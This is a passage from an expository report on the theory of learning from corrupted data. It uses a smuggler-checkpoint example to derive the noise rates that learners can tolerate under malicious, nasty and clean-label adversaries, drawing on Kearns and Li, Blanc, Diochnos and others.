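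These results all assume that the official's final rule is deterministic, meaning that it treats travellers of the same kind alike. It is therefore either right about every v or wrong about all of them. A randomised hypothesis can instead toss a coin for each traveller, and its error is the probability of a wrong decision over both the random choice of traveller and the coin toss.

At the limit, the official can escape the trap by arresting each traveller of kind v with probability one half. Half of the decisions about v are then wrong whichever rule is true, so the error is ε/2, which is below ε. The official must toss the coin again for every traveller, because a single toss at the end of training would pick c₁ or c₂ at random and give a bad rule half of the time.

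To defeat a randomised hypothesis, the adversary needs a checkpoint where v is twice as common, with D(v) = 2ε. A fair coin then gives an error of exactly ε, which is no longer good enough, and any other coin does worse under one of the two rules. The labels on v balance when (1 − η)2ε = η, so the limit becomes

η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.091 to 0.167. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* establishes this higher limit, which Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman, Fischer, Shamir and Simon published in a 1999 journal article.

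This theorem does not hold for hypotheses that use coin tosses, although Kearns and Li remark that all the results in their paper do. The official who tosses a fair coin on v is a counterexample, and the same method works against the four instances in their proof.

Randomised hypotheses also require far fewer examples. According to the paper on randomised hypotheses, the order of d/ε examples is enough for any class of VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors, even at noise rates slightly above ε/(1 + ε). With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 examples times a constant and logarithmic factors, whereas a deterministic rule at η = 0.09 needs the order of 143,000. The official no longer has to find out which label on v has a lead of one per cent, because a coin toss is good enough. Near the new limit of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), however, every learner needs the order of dε/Δ² examples, where Δ is now the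 gap between the noise rate and that limit.

### Is the distribution contrived?

The proof uses a distribution with only two kinds of example, in exactly the proportions that suit the adversary. Diochnos calls this distribution pathological. He also says that proofs of this type have often been a weakness of PAC learning, because an algorithm can lose its guarantee because of one artificial distribution that nobody expects to meet.

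One reply is that the guarantee was always meant to cover every distribution. Servedio explains that this is required because the people who design a learning algorithm may know little about where it will be used. A single distribution on which no algorithm can meet the guarantee is therefore enough to show that the guarantee is impossible.

That reply will not satisfy an official who knows the local traffic and cares only about that, but the construction also works with a less contrived mix of travellers. Suppose the official records twenty attributes and knows that every combination of them is equally common. The rules c₁ and c₂ disagree on nervous travellers with a one-way ticket and light luggage, who make up one eighth of the traffic. Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary picks one of these disputed travellers at random and gives the wrong label. At η = 1/9, each kind of disputed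 traveller appears equally often with either label, so the records again look the same under both rules.

Any hypothesis the official chooses must differ from c₁ or c₂ on at least half of the disputed travellers, which is one sixteenth of the traffic. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below 1/16 at this noise rate. The general limit for ε = 1/16 is η = 1/17, so knowing that the traffic is uniform raises the limit by less than a factor of two.

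The same argument covers smaller values of ε. Each added condition halves the share of travellers who satisfy a conjunction, so with enough attributes the adversary can find two conjunctions that disagree on at least 2ε but less than 4ε of the traffic. The tolerable rate of malicious errors for conjunctions under a uniform distribution therefore stays below 4ε.

A distribution does protect the official if the plausible rules disagree on either very few travellers or very many. Suppose that u and v are again the only kinds of traveller, but v makes up 30 per cent of the traffic. The adversary then needs η = 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, to balance the labels. An official with ε = 0.1 can withstand any rate below that at this checkpoint, and this limit is more than twice the one the theorem gives in general. Some algorithms for known, well-behaved distributions also have better guarantees than algorithms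 for arbitrary distributions.

The theorem covers almost any class of practical interest, because it requires only two rules that agree on one instance and disagree on another. However, it does not predict how an actual source of errors will behave. The malicious model also allows an adversary that returns honest examples, or one that only flips labels at random. A data set with 20 per cent errors may therefore be usable for ε = 0.1, but the error rate alone cannot guarantee that accuracy.

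### The accuracy that remains

An official whose records contain too many malicious errors for ε = 0.1 can still have a guarantee for a larger ε. If the rate of malicious errors is η, the smallest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η), which comes from solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states the limit in this form. (Nasty noise is a stronger model in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.) For randomised hypotheses, the smallest error is half as large, η/(2(1 − η)).

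| Rate of malicious errors | No deterministic rule can guarantee an error below | No randomised rule can guarantee an error below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

With 5 per cent malicious errors, an official can therefore bring the guaranteed error as close to 5.3 per cent as desired by collecting more records, but no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower error. With 5 per cent random flips, collecting more records would bring the error as close to zero as desired.

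With unlimited computing time, malicious noise doesn't change which classes are learnable. Blanc and colleagues note that for any class learnable from unaltered data, a brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most examples reduces the error to a constant multiple of η.

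## Which of the adversary's powers lowers the rate

Malicious noise gives the adversary two powers that are absent under random label noise. The adversary can choose which label the official sees, and it can replace the traveller. An adversary with only one of these powers does far less harm than one with both. To show this, the next three subsections still use a coin to pick the examples and change only what the adversary may do with them.

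### Wrong labels only

An adversary that can change only labels produces malicious classification noise. Every traveller is drawn from the distribution D, and each record is independently selected with probability η. The adversary can give the selected records any labels it likes, and it can base its choices on all earlier records.

Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan showing that this adversary is no more harmful than random label flips. At any noise rate below one half, a minimum-disagreement learner succeeds with the number of examples that suffices under random label noise.

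The proof compares the two kinds of noise on the same travellers and the same coin tosses:

1. Suppose that random noise flips every picked label. With m examples, the true rule then contradicts fewer records than every bad hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The adversary can depart from this only by leaving some picked labels correct. Each time it does so, the true rule contradicts one record fewer.
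3. A bad hypothesis that agrees with the true rule about that traveller also contradicts one record fewer, and a bad hypothesis that disagrees contradicts one more. The lead of the true rule therefore stays the same or grows by two.

Whenever the adversary leaves a picked label unflipped, that either helps the true rule or makes no difference. This holds however the adversary chooses, so knowing the earlier records doesn't help it. The limit is exactly one half, because an adversary that flips every picked label is equivalent to random noise. Diochnos remarks that the word "malicious" is slightly paradoxical here, since this adversary generally leaves fewer wrong labels than random noise at the same rate.

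At the checkpoint with travellers u and v, an adversary with η = 0.4 can mislabel only about 40 per cent of the records of v, so most of them stay correct. Mislabelling records of u doesn't help it mislead the official about v.

The theorem also covers Massart noise, in which the probability of a flip may vary between kinds of traveller but never exceeds a bound η_b below one half. Diochnos gives the example of human experts who find some instances harder to label than others. An adversary with a coin of rate η_b can imitate this noise by using only some of its opportunities on the easier kinds. The bound must hold for every kind of traveller. In the earlier checkpoint example with two kinds of smuggler, fewer than half of all labels were wrong, but the learner failed because 60 per cent of the labels on the rare kind were wrong.

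Random flips preserve the order of all hypotheses by true error, whereas chosen flips only keep the true rule ahead of the others, so the guarantee against chosen flips depends on the class containing the true rule. Suppose it does not, and the official must choose between a rule that misjudges a kind of traveller making up 10 per cent of the traffic and one that misjudges a different kind making up 15 per cent. If η = 0.4 and the adversary flips labels only on the second kind, the better rule contradicts 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 16 per cent of the records and the worse rule only 0.6 × 0.15 = 9 per cent, so a minimum-disagreement learner chooses the worse one.

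### Altered instances with correct labels

Now suppose that the adversary may replace each picked traveller with another but must give the new traveller's correct label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, study such an adversary and also restrict it to travellers in the support of D. They call its examples "defensible" because the adversary can always claim that they came from the honest source. The adversary might show the official the same traveller repeatedly, or choose travellers that suit its purpose given everything the official has seen so far.

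A learner that outputs any rule consistent with all the records still succeeds. The true rule always fits, because every label is correct. A bad hypothesis fails to fit a new record with probability at least (1 − η)ε, since the record is honest with probability 1 − η and an honest record contradicts the hypothesis with probability at least ε. This holds whatever the earlier records were, so the hypothesis survives m records with probability at most (1 − (1 − η)ε)^m. The argument for error-free data then gives

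m = ln(|H|/δ) / ((1 − η)ε),

which is 1/(1 − η) times the number of examples needed without an adversary. For the class of about a million conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the official needs 169 honest records. With half of the records open to alteration the number is 338, and with nine tenths it is 1,686. The learner can tolerate any rate below 1.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this by counting the untouched examples. For any small margin q and large enough m, at least (1 − η − q)m of the m examples are almost certainly untouched, and these are enough to rule out the bad hypotheses.

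Even the elimination algorithm, which a single false label can ruin, is safe from this adversary. It removes a condition only when a traveller labelled "smuggler" fails to meet it. Every traveller with that label is a smuggler, so the algorithm never removes a condition that belongs in the true rule.

### Both powers together

Neither power alone brings the limit below one half, but together they reduce it to ε/(1 + ε). The next table shows why, using average counts for 1,100 records with ε = 0.1 and η = 1/11. The coin lets each adversary act on 100 records, about 90 for travellers of kind u and 10 for kind v.

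| What the adversary may change | u, correct label | v, correct label | v, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 990 | 110 | 0 |
| Only the label | 990 | 100 | 10 |
| Only the instance | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 900 | 100 | 100 |

An adversary that can change only labels has to waste the 90 opportunities on u. An adversary that can change only instances could turn the travellers of kind u into kind v, but their labels would be correct and would help the official. In the table, it hides ten of them instead. An adversary with both powers can use all 100 opportunities to put wrong labels on v, which is enough to match the honest records.

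Being able to both alter instances and give wrong labels makes the adversary more harmful because it can concentrate the wrong labels on a small part of the distribution. Kearns and Li emphasise that the malicious adversary can alter the examples, but altering the instances does this damage only if the labels can be wrong too.

### When the adversary picks the examples

An adversary can also concentrate wrong labels in one place by choosing which records to corrupt. In the model called nasty classification noise, no coin selects the records, and the adversary may change the labels on any share η of them.

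At the checkpoint where v makes up a share ε of the traffic, the adversary flips each label on v with probability one half. On average, this corrupts only ε/2 of all records, or 50 in 1,000 when ε = 0.1, but it makes half of the labels on v wrong, whichever of the two rules is true. The official needs to be right about v but can't tell the rules apart, so no learner that outputs a deterministic rule can tolerate a rate of ε/2 or more.

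A minimum-disagreement learner succeeds when η is below ε/2 and it has enough data. Before the adversary acts, the true rule contradicts no records and a bad hypothesis contradicts at least a share ε of them, apart from chance variation. Each flip adds at most one contradiction to the true rule's count and removes at most one from the bad hypothesis's. After the adversary has used its whole budget, the true rule contradicts at most a share η of the records and the bad hypothesis at least ε − η. The true rule therefore contradicts fewer records whenever η < ε − η, or η < ε/2.

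The coin therefore makes wrong labels benign by spreading the opportunities for error in proportion to D, which keeps wrong labels in the minority on every kind of traveller. But an adversary that chooses the records can make half of the labels on v wrong with an overall error rate of only 5 per cent.

Free choice also lets an adversary do harm with correctly labelled alterations, by replacing every traveller of kind v with a correctly labelled one of kind u. The official then never sees v and has to guess. This requires an error rate of ε. Below that rate, a consistent learner succeeds with enough data, because the adversary cannot remove every record that contradicts a bad hypothesis. The limit is twice as high as for label flips because a flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, whereas this adversary can only remove correct ones.

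The full version of *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) contains an impossibility result for this kind of adversary. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the adversary sees an honest example before deciding to replace it. An adversary that picks positions in the sequence without seeing the examples there cannot target v.

### An attack under a uniform distribution

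The argument for ε/2 relies on the rules disagreeing about one common kind of traveller. Diochnos gives an example where minimum disagreement fails even though every combination of attributes is equally common. Its rules depend only on how many attributes a traveller has.

Suppose that the official notes 100 attributes and that ε = 0.1. Travellers with exactly 50 attributes make up 8.0 per cent of the traffic, and travellers with exactly 58 make up 2.2 per cent. The adversary flips slightly more than half of the labels in these two groups, or about 5.1 per cent of all records. A minimum-disagreement learner chooses the majority label for each number of attributes, so it is wrong about everyone in both groups, and its error is 10.2 per cent, slightly above ε.

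Diochnos proves that any budget above ε/2 suffices for this attack if there are enough attributes. As the number of attributes grows, the share of travellers with any particular number of them shrinks. The adversary can then combine groups whose total share is just above ε and flip slightly more than half of their labels.

### Nasty noise and the table of limits

The strongest adversary in this comparison chooses which examples to corrupt and can replace them with anything. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this model. After D produces all m honest examples, the adversary, which knows the target concept, looks at the whole sample and replaces some of the examples. In the version that Blanc, Huang and colleagues use, the number it may replace is random and averages ηm. Diochnos classes nasty noise as a poisoning attack, reserving that term for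 adversaries that choose their examples and have a fixed budget.

For deterministic rules, the limit is again ε/2. Replacing a whole record, like flipping a label, adds at most one contradiction to the true rule's count and removes at most one from a bad hypothesis's count, so the earlier argument still holds. If an adversary can already choose which labels to flip, the power to replace whole records doesn't lower this limit further.

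The table below gives the limit for each case. Each limit is the rate below which some learner using a deterministic rule, with unlimited data and computing time, succeeds on every target and distribution.

| Who picks the examples | What may change | Name of the model | Limit | Value for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Label, always flipped | Random classification noise | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Label, as the adversary chooses | Malicious classification noise | 1/2 | 0.5 |
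| Coin | Instance, with its correct label | Correctly labelled alterations | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | Instance and label | Malicious noise | ε/(1 + ε) | 0.0909 |
| Adversary | Instance, with its correct label | Correctly labelled alterations, freely placed | ε | 0.1 |
| Adversary | Label | Nasty classification noise | ε/2 | 0.05 |
| Adversary | Instance and label | Nasty noise | ε/2 | 0.05 |

The limit depends on ε whenever the adversary can concentrate its corruptions on a region it chooses and use them to mislead the official there. In the other cases, more data makes up for the errors.

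### Randomised rules

An official who may toss a coin for each traveller can tolerate more errors. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out the smallest error that randomised rules like this can guarantee. The next table converts these errors into limits on the noise rate.

| Model | Smallest guaranteed error | Limit on the noise rate | Value for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(2(1 − η)) | 2ε/(1 + 2ε) | 0.167 |
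| Nasty classification noise | η | ε | 0.1 |
| Nasty noise | 3η/2 | 2ε/3 | 0.067 |

With randomised rules, the power to replace travellers matters again. Nasty noise is harder to tolerate than freely placed label errors because each replacement can do harm in two places, by hiding one traveller and adding a false record about another.

Suppose the adversary may corrupt 10 per cent of the records. Kind v makes up 10 per cent of the traffic, and kind w, whose members are smugglers, makes up another 10 per cent. The rest are innocent travellers of so many kinds that most kinds never appear in the records. The official knows that at most one kind besides v consists of smugglers, but not which. The adversary replaces every record of w with a wrongly labelled record of v.

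The labels on v are now evenly split, so the official tosses a coin and is wrong about half of these travellers, or 5 per cent of the traffic. The official has never seen w and has no reason to suspect it more than any other unseen kind. Arresting unseen kinds at random would cause far more errors than it prevented, so the official lets them all through and misjudges another 10 per cent of the traffic. The total error is 15 per cent, or 3η/2.

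An official who knew the true distribution would notice that a tenth of the usual traffic was missing. Blanc proves that a learner designed for a known distribution can reduce the error under nasty noise to η, the same as for freely placed label errors.

Blanc also shows that a deterministic rule can do nearly as well as a randomised one if no single instance is common. In the example with 100 attributes, the official could use a fixed, arbitrary pattern to arrest about half of the travellers with 50 attributes and half of those with 58. The error would be about 5 per cent instead of 10. This rule is outside the original class because it treats travellers with the same number of attributes differently. Diochnos's attack therefore defeats minimum disagreement but not every learner.

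### Whether it helps to see the whole sample

A nasty adversary sees the whole sample before it acts, but it could enforce the limit of ε/2 without seeing it, by deciding before the first traveller arrives to flip half of the labels on v. An adversary that commits in advance to a corrupted distribution is called oblivious, and one that reacts to the actual sample is called adaptive. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether an adaptive adversary is stronger.

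An adaptive adversary is stronger than an oblivious one against some algorithms. In one artificial example, the data are fair coin tosses, and the algorithm reports whether the number of heads is divisible by 100. For a large sample, an oblivious adversary can hardly affect the probability of either answer. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change up to 50 tosses to get the answer it wants. The authors also mention a more practical case, a method that selects relevant attributes using the Lasso, a standard regression technique. The method often selects the wrong attributes when an adaptive adversary adds data, but succeeds when an oblivious one does.

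The remedy is to collect more data than the algorithm needs and run the algorithm on a random subset. The adversary can still react to the full sample but can't know which records the algorithm will use. Blanc, Lange and colleagues prove that this works for every algorithm if the adversary can only add examples, a setting that includes malicious noise. The sample has to be larger by a polynomial factor, which must depend on the logarithm of the number of possible instances.

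Algorithms that use only statistical queries don't need this remedy. The paper shows that they behave nearly the same way under both kinds of adversary, for all the standard noise models. It conjectures that the equivalence also holds for other algorithms and other kinds of corruption. Blanc reports that a later paper proved this for label errors, up to polynomial factors in data and computing time.

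### Malicious and nasty noise for efficient algorithms

With unlimited computing time, the limits for malicious and nasty noise differ by less than a factor of two for deterministic rules and less than a factor of three for randomised ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues find that how close the two limits are for efficient algorithms depends on whether the algorithm must work for every distribution.

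If it must, the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn with error ε under malicious noise at rate η is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about

ε(1 − η) + η.

The full proof is long, but the formula has a simple interpretation. Replacing a record means deleting one and adding another. The deletions change the distribution of the honest records from D to another distribution D′, and the additions act like malicious noise added to D′. An algorithm that works for every distribution also works for D′, so its error on the remaining share 1 − η is at most ε. At worst, it is also wrong about the whole deleted share η. For deterministic rules, the smallest possible ε under malicious noise is η/(1 − η), and the formula then gives 2η, which matches the limit for nasty noise.

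An algorithm designed for one fixed distribution may fail on D′, and here the two kinds of noise can be very far apart. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on this assumption. For any number r, however large, there is then a class of rules and a noise rate η with two properties when all instances are equally common:

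- An efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η.
- No efficient algorithm achieves even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

The algorithm that succeeds under malicious noise uses contradictions between records. If the same traveller appears with both labels, at least one of the records must be corrupt, which reveals something about what the adversary is doing.

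Many algorithms do not use this clue. Blanc, Huang and colleagues define a class of algorithms whose output doesn't change if someone adds the same instance to the data twice, once with each label. Minimum disagreement behaves this way because such a pair adds exactly one contradiction to every hypothesis's count. For these algorithms, the two kinds of noise differ by at most about a factor of two in the rate, even for a fixed distribution. An adversary that cannot delete a record can cancel it by adding the same instance with the opposite label, so it can match one replacement with two additions. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of two is unavoidable.

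### Correct examples aimed at one traveller

If the examples an adversary can alter are chosen by coin flip, correctly labelled alterations cannot keep the average error high. But an adversary may care about only one traveller, such as a particular smuggler who needs to get past the official.

Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm would misjudge this traveller with probability μ after training on honest data. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that an adversary that uses only correct labels can raise this probability to at least μ/(1 − η(1 − μ)) (a simplified form of their formula). With μ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 0.12 at η = 0.2 and 0.18 at η = 0.5. The adversary draws ordinary travellers from D and tends to discard those that would make the mistake less likely. The attack works against any algorithm that already has a noticeable chance of misjudging the traveller, but collecting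 more data can reduce that chance.

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), by Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao, gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker knows the true rule, the training data and the traveller whom the official will judge, and can add any set of correctly labelled examples. A traveller is attackable if some such set makes the algorithm misjudge them. The attackable rate is the probability that a traveller from D is attackable. It is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can choose to add nothing.

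Suppose the rule is "arrest anyone whose luggage weighs more than 20 kg", and the official knows the form of the rule but not the weight. The heaviest innocent luggage in the records weighs 19.8 kg and the lightest smuggler's luggage 20.3 kg. The official sets the threshold halfway between them, at 20.05 kg, and so correctly arrests a smuggler with 20.1 kg. If the attacker adds an innocent traveller with exactly 20 kg to the records, the threshold moves to 20.15 kg and the smuggler gets through. If the attacker instead adds a smuggler with slightly more than 20 kg, the threshold drops to about 19.9 kg and some innocent travellers are arrested. Everyone between 19.9 and 20.15 kg is therefore attackable. This range is five times as wide as the range from 20 to 20.05 kg, where the official was already making mistakes.

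This weakness depends on the algorithm. An official who sets the threshold at the lightest smuggler's luggage makes mistakes only between 20 and 20.3 kg. Adding correct examples can only bring that threshold closer to 20 kg, so the attacker can't cause new mistakes. The records leave the same range of possible thresholds, 19.8 to 20.3 kg, in both cases. Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao likewise note that a large region of disagreement among the consistent rules doesn't always lead to a high attackable rate.

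## What examples of zero true probability add

The records a malicious adversary sends to the official can describe travellers who never pass the checkpoint. Kearns and Li single out such examples of zero probability when they explain why malicious errors do more damage than random ones. But the official is tested only on travellers from D, so, as Diochnos notes, a hypothesis can have zero error even if it differs from the target concept outside the support of D. Such a record can therefore do harm only by changing the official's decisions about travellers who do pass, and whether it does so depends on how the official learns.

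### Kearns and Li's proof with two oracles

The original proof of the ε/(1 + ε) limit seems to rely on examples of zero probability. In Kearns and Li's setting, the official asks one oracle for smugglers and another for innocent travellers. The proof needs two rules and four instances, which they call u, v, w and x. (The letters u and v had other meanings in the single-oracle proof.) At the checkpoint, the rules could be:

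- c₁: arrest nervous travellers with a one-way ticket.
- c₂: arrest nervous travellers with heavy luggage.

| Instance | Traveller | Under c₁ | Under c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (110) | nervous, one-way ticket, light luggage | smuggler | innocent |
| v (111) | nervous, one-way ticket, heavy luggage | smuggler | smuggler |
| w (101) | nervous, return ticket, heavy luggage | innocent | smuggler |
| x (100) | nervous, return ticket, light luggage | innocent | innocent |

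The rules disagree about u and w. Whichever rule is true, one of them is a fraction ε of the smugglers and the other is a fraction ε of the innocent travellers. The rest of the smugglers are of kind v, and the rest of the innocent travellers are of kind x. The hypothesis must have an error below ε on each group separately, so it must classify all four kinds correctly.

When a request for a smuggler goes wrong, the adversary returns whichever of u and w is really innocent. When a request for an innocent traveller goes wrong, it returns the other one. With ε = 0.1 and η = 1/11, the official receives these average numbers from 1,100 requests to each oracle:

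| Request | Traveller returned | If c₁ is true | If c₂ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | u | 100, honest | 100, false |
| Smuggler | v | 900, honest | 900, honest |
| Smuggler | w | 100, false | 100, honest |
| Innocent | u | 100, false | 100, honest |
| Innocent | w | 100, honest | 100, false |
| Innocent | x | 900, honest | 900, honest |

The numbers are the same in both columns, so the official cannot tell which rule is true.

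If c₁ is true, the smuggler oracle returns w, which has zero probability among smugglers but makes up a tenth of innocent travellers. An official who believes the false records and arrests every w therefore has an error of ε on innocent travellers and fails.

With two oracles, every wrong label produces an example that has zero probability under the distribution of the oracle that returned it, even under random classification noise. Zero probability in this sense therefore means only that the label is wrong. The single-oracle proof also uses only instances that have positive probability under the true distribution.

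Examples of zero true probability cannot lower the tolerable error rate below ε/(1 + ε). Given enough data and computing time, a learner that chooses the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds at any error rate below that limit, wherever the adversary places its false examples.

### False records that are harmless to memorise

A different case arises when a kind of traveller has zero probability under the whole of D. The following example of this case is original to this report, not taken from Kearns and Li's paper. It uses the same two rules and four kinds of traveller, but there is only one oracle, and one of the disputed kinds never passes the checkpoint.

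| Kind | Share of traffic if c₁ is true | Share of traffic if c₂ is true | Records in 1,100, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (111) | 50% | 50% | 500, label "smuggler" |
| x (100) | 40% | 40% | 400, label "innocent" |
| u (110) | 10% | never passes | 100, label "smuggler" |
| w (101) | never passes | 10% | 100, label "smuggler" |

The adversary uses its share of 1/11 to send false records of w if c₁ is true and false records of u if c₂ is true. The records are again identical in the two cases.

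If the official must choose c₁ or c₂, they have to guess, and the wrong choice misjudges 10 per cent of the traffic, which is too much for ε = 0.1. Allowing every other conjunction doesn't help, because a conjunction under which both u and w are arrested can't contain a condition about tickets or luggage, so x is arrested too.

An official who may use any rule can memorise what the records show and arrest u, v and w but not x. This rule makes no mistakes in either case, because its one decision based on false records concerns a traveller who never appears.

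If the adversary can only invent impossible travellers, memorising works at any noise rate below 1, given enough data, because every record of a traveller who does pass has a correct label and the false records concern other kinds. A real adversary would not restrict itself to this. It could mislabel a disputed kind that does pass, and then no deterministic rule is safe at a noise rate of 1/11.

Memorising an example that has zero probability under D also stops being harmless if the attacker can present that example at test time, because the learner is then no longer tested on D alone. This happens with triggers in neural networks, which are planted patterns that cause a wrong answer.

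In a related result, Blanc proves that an algorithm that may only choose at random among rules from the class cannot always reach the lowest error possible for randomised hypotheses, even with unlimited data. His algorithm for malicious noise is not restricted in this way, because it takes majority votes among up to seven rules from the class.

Memorising can require a lot of data, because the official must have seen most of the traffic. If there are N kinds of traveller, then after m honest records the kinds that have not appeared make up on average at most N/(2.72m) of the traffic. For the eight kinds in the three-attribute example, 30 honest records bring this average below 10 per cent. With twenty attributes there are about a million kinds, and the same calculation gives 3.9 million records, whereas 3,500 are enough to learn a conjunction from honest data.

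According to Blanc, an earlier method for malicious noise, by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, reached the best possible error by a strategy based partly on memorising, but it also needed more examples than there are possible instances. Blanc's algorithm needs only on the order of d/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d, where ε is here the amount by which the error may exceed the best possible.

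### When every traveller is new

With 100 attributes there are about 10^30 kinds of traveller, so almost everyone who arrives after training is of a kind the official has never seen. The official must judge new kinds by their resemblance to old ones, and false records of impossible travellers can affect those judgements.

The two rules from the single-oracle proof, "nervous and one-way ticket" and "nervous, one-way ticket and heavy luggage", disagree about nervous travellers with a one-way ticket and light luggage. Suppose these travellers make up 20 per cent of the traffic. The other 97 attributes divide them into about 1.6 × 10^29 kinds. Suppose also that only half of these kinds, chosen at random, ever pass the checkpoint.

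The adversary invents travellers from the half that never pass and gives them the wrong label. At η = 1/6, every 1,200 records include on average 200 honest and 200 false ones from the disputed group. Each describes a different kind of traveller, so no two records contradict each other. The official cannot tell which 200 are false, because a real kind seen once looks just like an invented kind seen once.

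The official could still memorise every false record without adding any errors, but this would not help with the next traveller in the group, who is of a new kind. As in the earlier example with uniform traffic, however the official decides, the decisions will be wrong for at least half of the group under one of the two rules. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below 0.1 at this noise rate.

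For general ε, the disputed group has a share of 2ε and the limit is 2ε/(1 + 2ε). This is the same limit as for randomised hypotheses, because arresting an arbitrary half of the new kinds has the same effect as tossing a coin. The limit is still of order ε, even though every false record now concerns a traveller with zero probability.

Rare instances cause a similar difficulty even without an adversary. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. If a sample of n examples contains just one from some subpopulation, the learner can't tell whether it is an outlier so rare that it can be ignored or comes from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the distribution. Many subpopulations of that size together account for a substantial share of the test examples. To get close to the lowest possible error, a learner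 therefore has to memorise both kinds of example.

Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rises if it ignores examples that appear only once, when there are 50,000 kinds of instance and 50,000 records, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the records are the only one of their kind. The lowest possible error is about 15 per cent in a task with ten balanced classes, and a learner that does not fit the single records has an error about 7 percentage points higher. An official who discarded every kind of traveller that appears only once, to guard against invented ones, would add a similar amount of error.

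*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) makes the same observation about distributions with many rare instances. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) assumes this and also assumes that the noise rate is low. At a high noise rate, memorising may do more harm than good because it also preserves the errors.

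The harm depends on how far the learner generalises from each record. Feldman assumes that a learner's decision about one example usually carries over to others in the same subpopulation, which is why memorising a rare but real example helps. If an invented traveller resembles real ones, its false label carries over to them in the same way.

### Learning from smugglers alone

An official may have records only of smugglers, for example because the service keeps files only on people it has caught. Kearns and Li study learners that see only positive examples like these, partly because negative examples may be rare in practice but still important to classify correctly. The learner's hypothesis must still be accurate on both positive and negative examples.

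Every error in these records is an example with zero probability among smugglers. It might describe a traveller who could never exist, whom the official can safely arrest, or an ordinary innocent one, whom the official must let through. The official has no records of innocent travellers to compare it with, and so cannot tell which it is.

Kearns and Li show how much harm this can do with a condition that they call positive t-splittable. A class satisfies it if it contains t concepts c₁, …, c_t for which there are instances u₁, …, u_t and v such that:

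- Every one of the t concepts labels v positive.
- Each concept c_j labels u_j negative and all the other u's positive.

For such a class, a learner that uses only positive examples cannot tolerate a malicious error rate of ε/(t − 1) or more when δ is below 1/t.

Conjunctions of n attributes satisfy the condition with t = n. To see this, let c_j be the rule "arrest anyone with attribute j", let v be a traveller with every attribute, and let u_j be a traveller who lacks only attribute j. With n = 101 and ε = 0.1, the limit on the error rate is 0.1/100, or one error in a thousand records.

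The proof uses the following checkpoint:

1. The true rule is c_j, but the official does not know j.
2. Ninety per cent of smugglers have all 101 attributes. The rest lack exactly one attribute other than j, and each of these 100 kinds makes up 0.1 per cent of smugglers.
3. Every innocent traveller lacks exactly attribute j.
4. Whenever an error occurs, the adversary adds one of these innocent travellers to the smuggler records.

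At an error rate of just under 0.1 per cent, all 101 kinds with a missing attribute appear equally often. One of them consists entirely of innocent travellers, but the learner can't tell which from the records. The limit is about a hundred times lower than ε/(1 + ε) because the false kind needs to appear only as often as one of the 100 rare kinds of smuggler, not as often as all of them together.

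Kearns and Li conclude that their theorem apparently needs the condition on δ, because the official could pick one of the 101 kinds at random, arrest only that kind, and let the other 100 through. Unless the arrested kind is the innocent one, this misjudges 99 kinds of smuggler, or 9.9 per cent of smugglers, and no innocent travellers. It therefore meets the target of ε = 0.1 with probability 100/101.

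The limit of 0.001 therefore applies only if the official wants to be more than about 99 per cent sure of success. For δ = 0.05, the same construction works with 19 disputed attributes, because 1/19 is slightly more than 0.05. The limit is then 0.1/18, or about 0.56 per cent, which is still far below the general limit of 9.1 per cent.

Random label noise does as much damage at this checkpoint as the adversary does. A wrong label puts an innocent traveller among the smugglers, and because there is only one kind of innocent traveller, the resulting record is exactly the one the adversary would have chosen. Elsewhere, random noise is mild because it spreads errors across the kinds of traveller in proportion to their traffic, but here all the innocent travellers are of one kind.

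Kearns and Li also have a version for random label noise that needs only two rules and applies to almost any class. It uses u, v and w from the two-oracle proof, with w as the only kind of innocent traveller if c₁ is true and u as the only kind if c₂ is true. Random errors at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) then produce the same smuggler records under both rules. The three "smuggler" rows of the earlier table show the counts for ε = 0.1. A learner that sees only smugglers therefore cannot tolerate an error rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, even when the errors are random.

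This theorem assumes that the official knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. If the official knew that the rate was exactly 0.2, they could identify the innocent travellers, who would outnumber the honest records of the disputed kind. But if the official knows only that the rate is at most 0.2, the rate could be 1/11, in which case the two kinds would be equally common. A malicious adversary doesn't need the official to be unsure of the rate, because it can lower its own error rate by sometimes returning honest examples.

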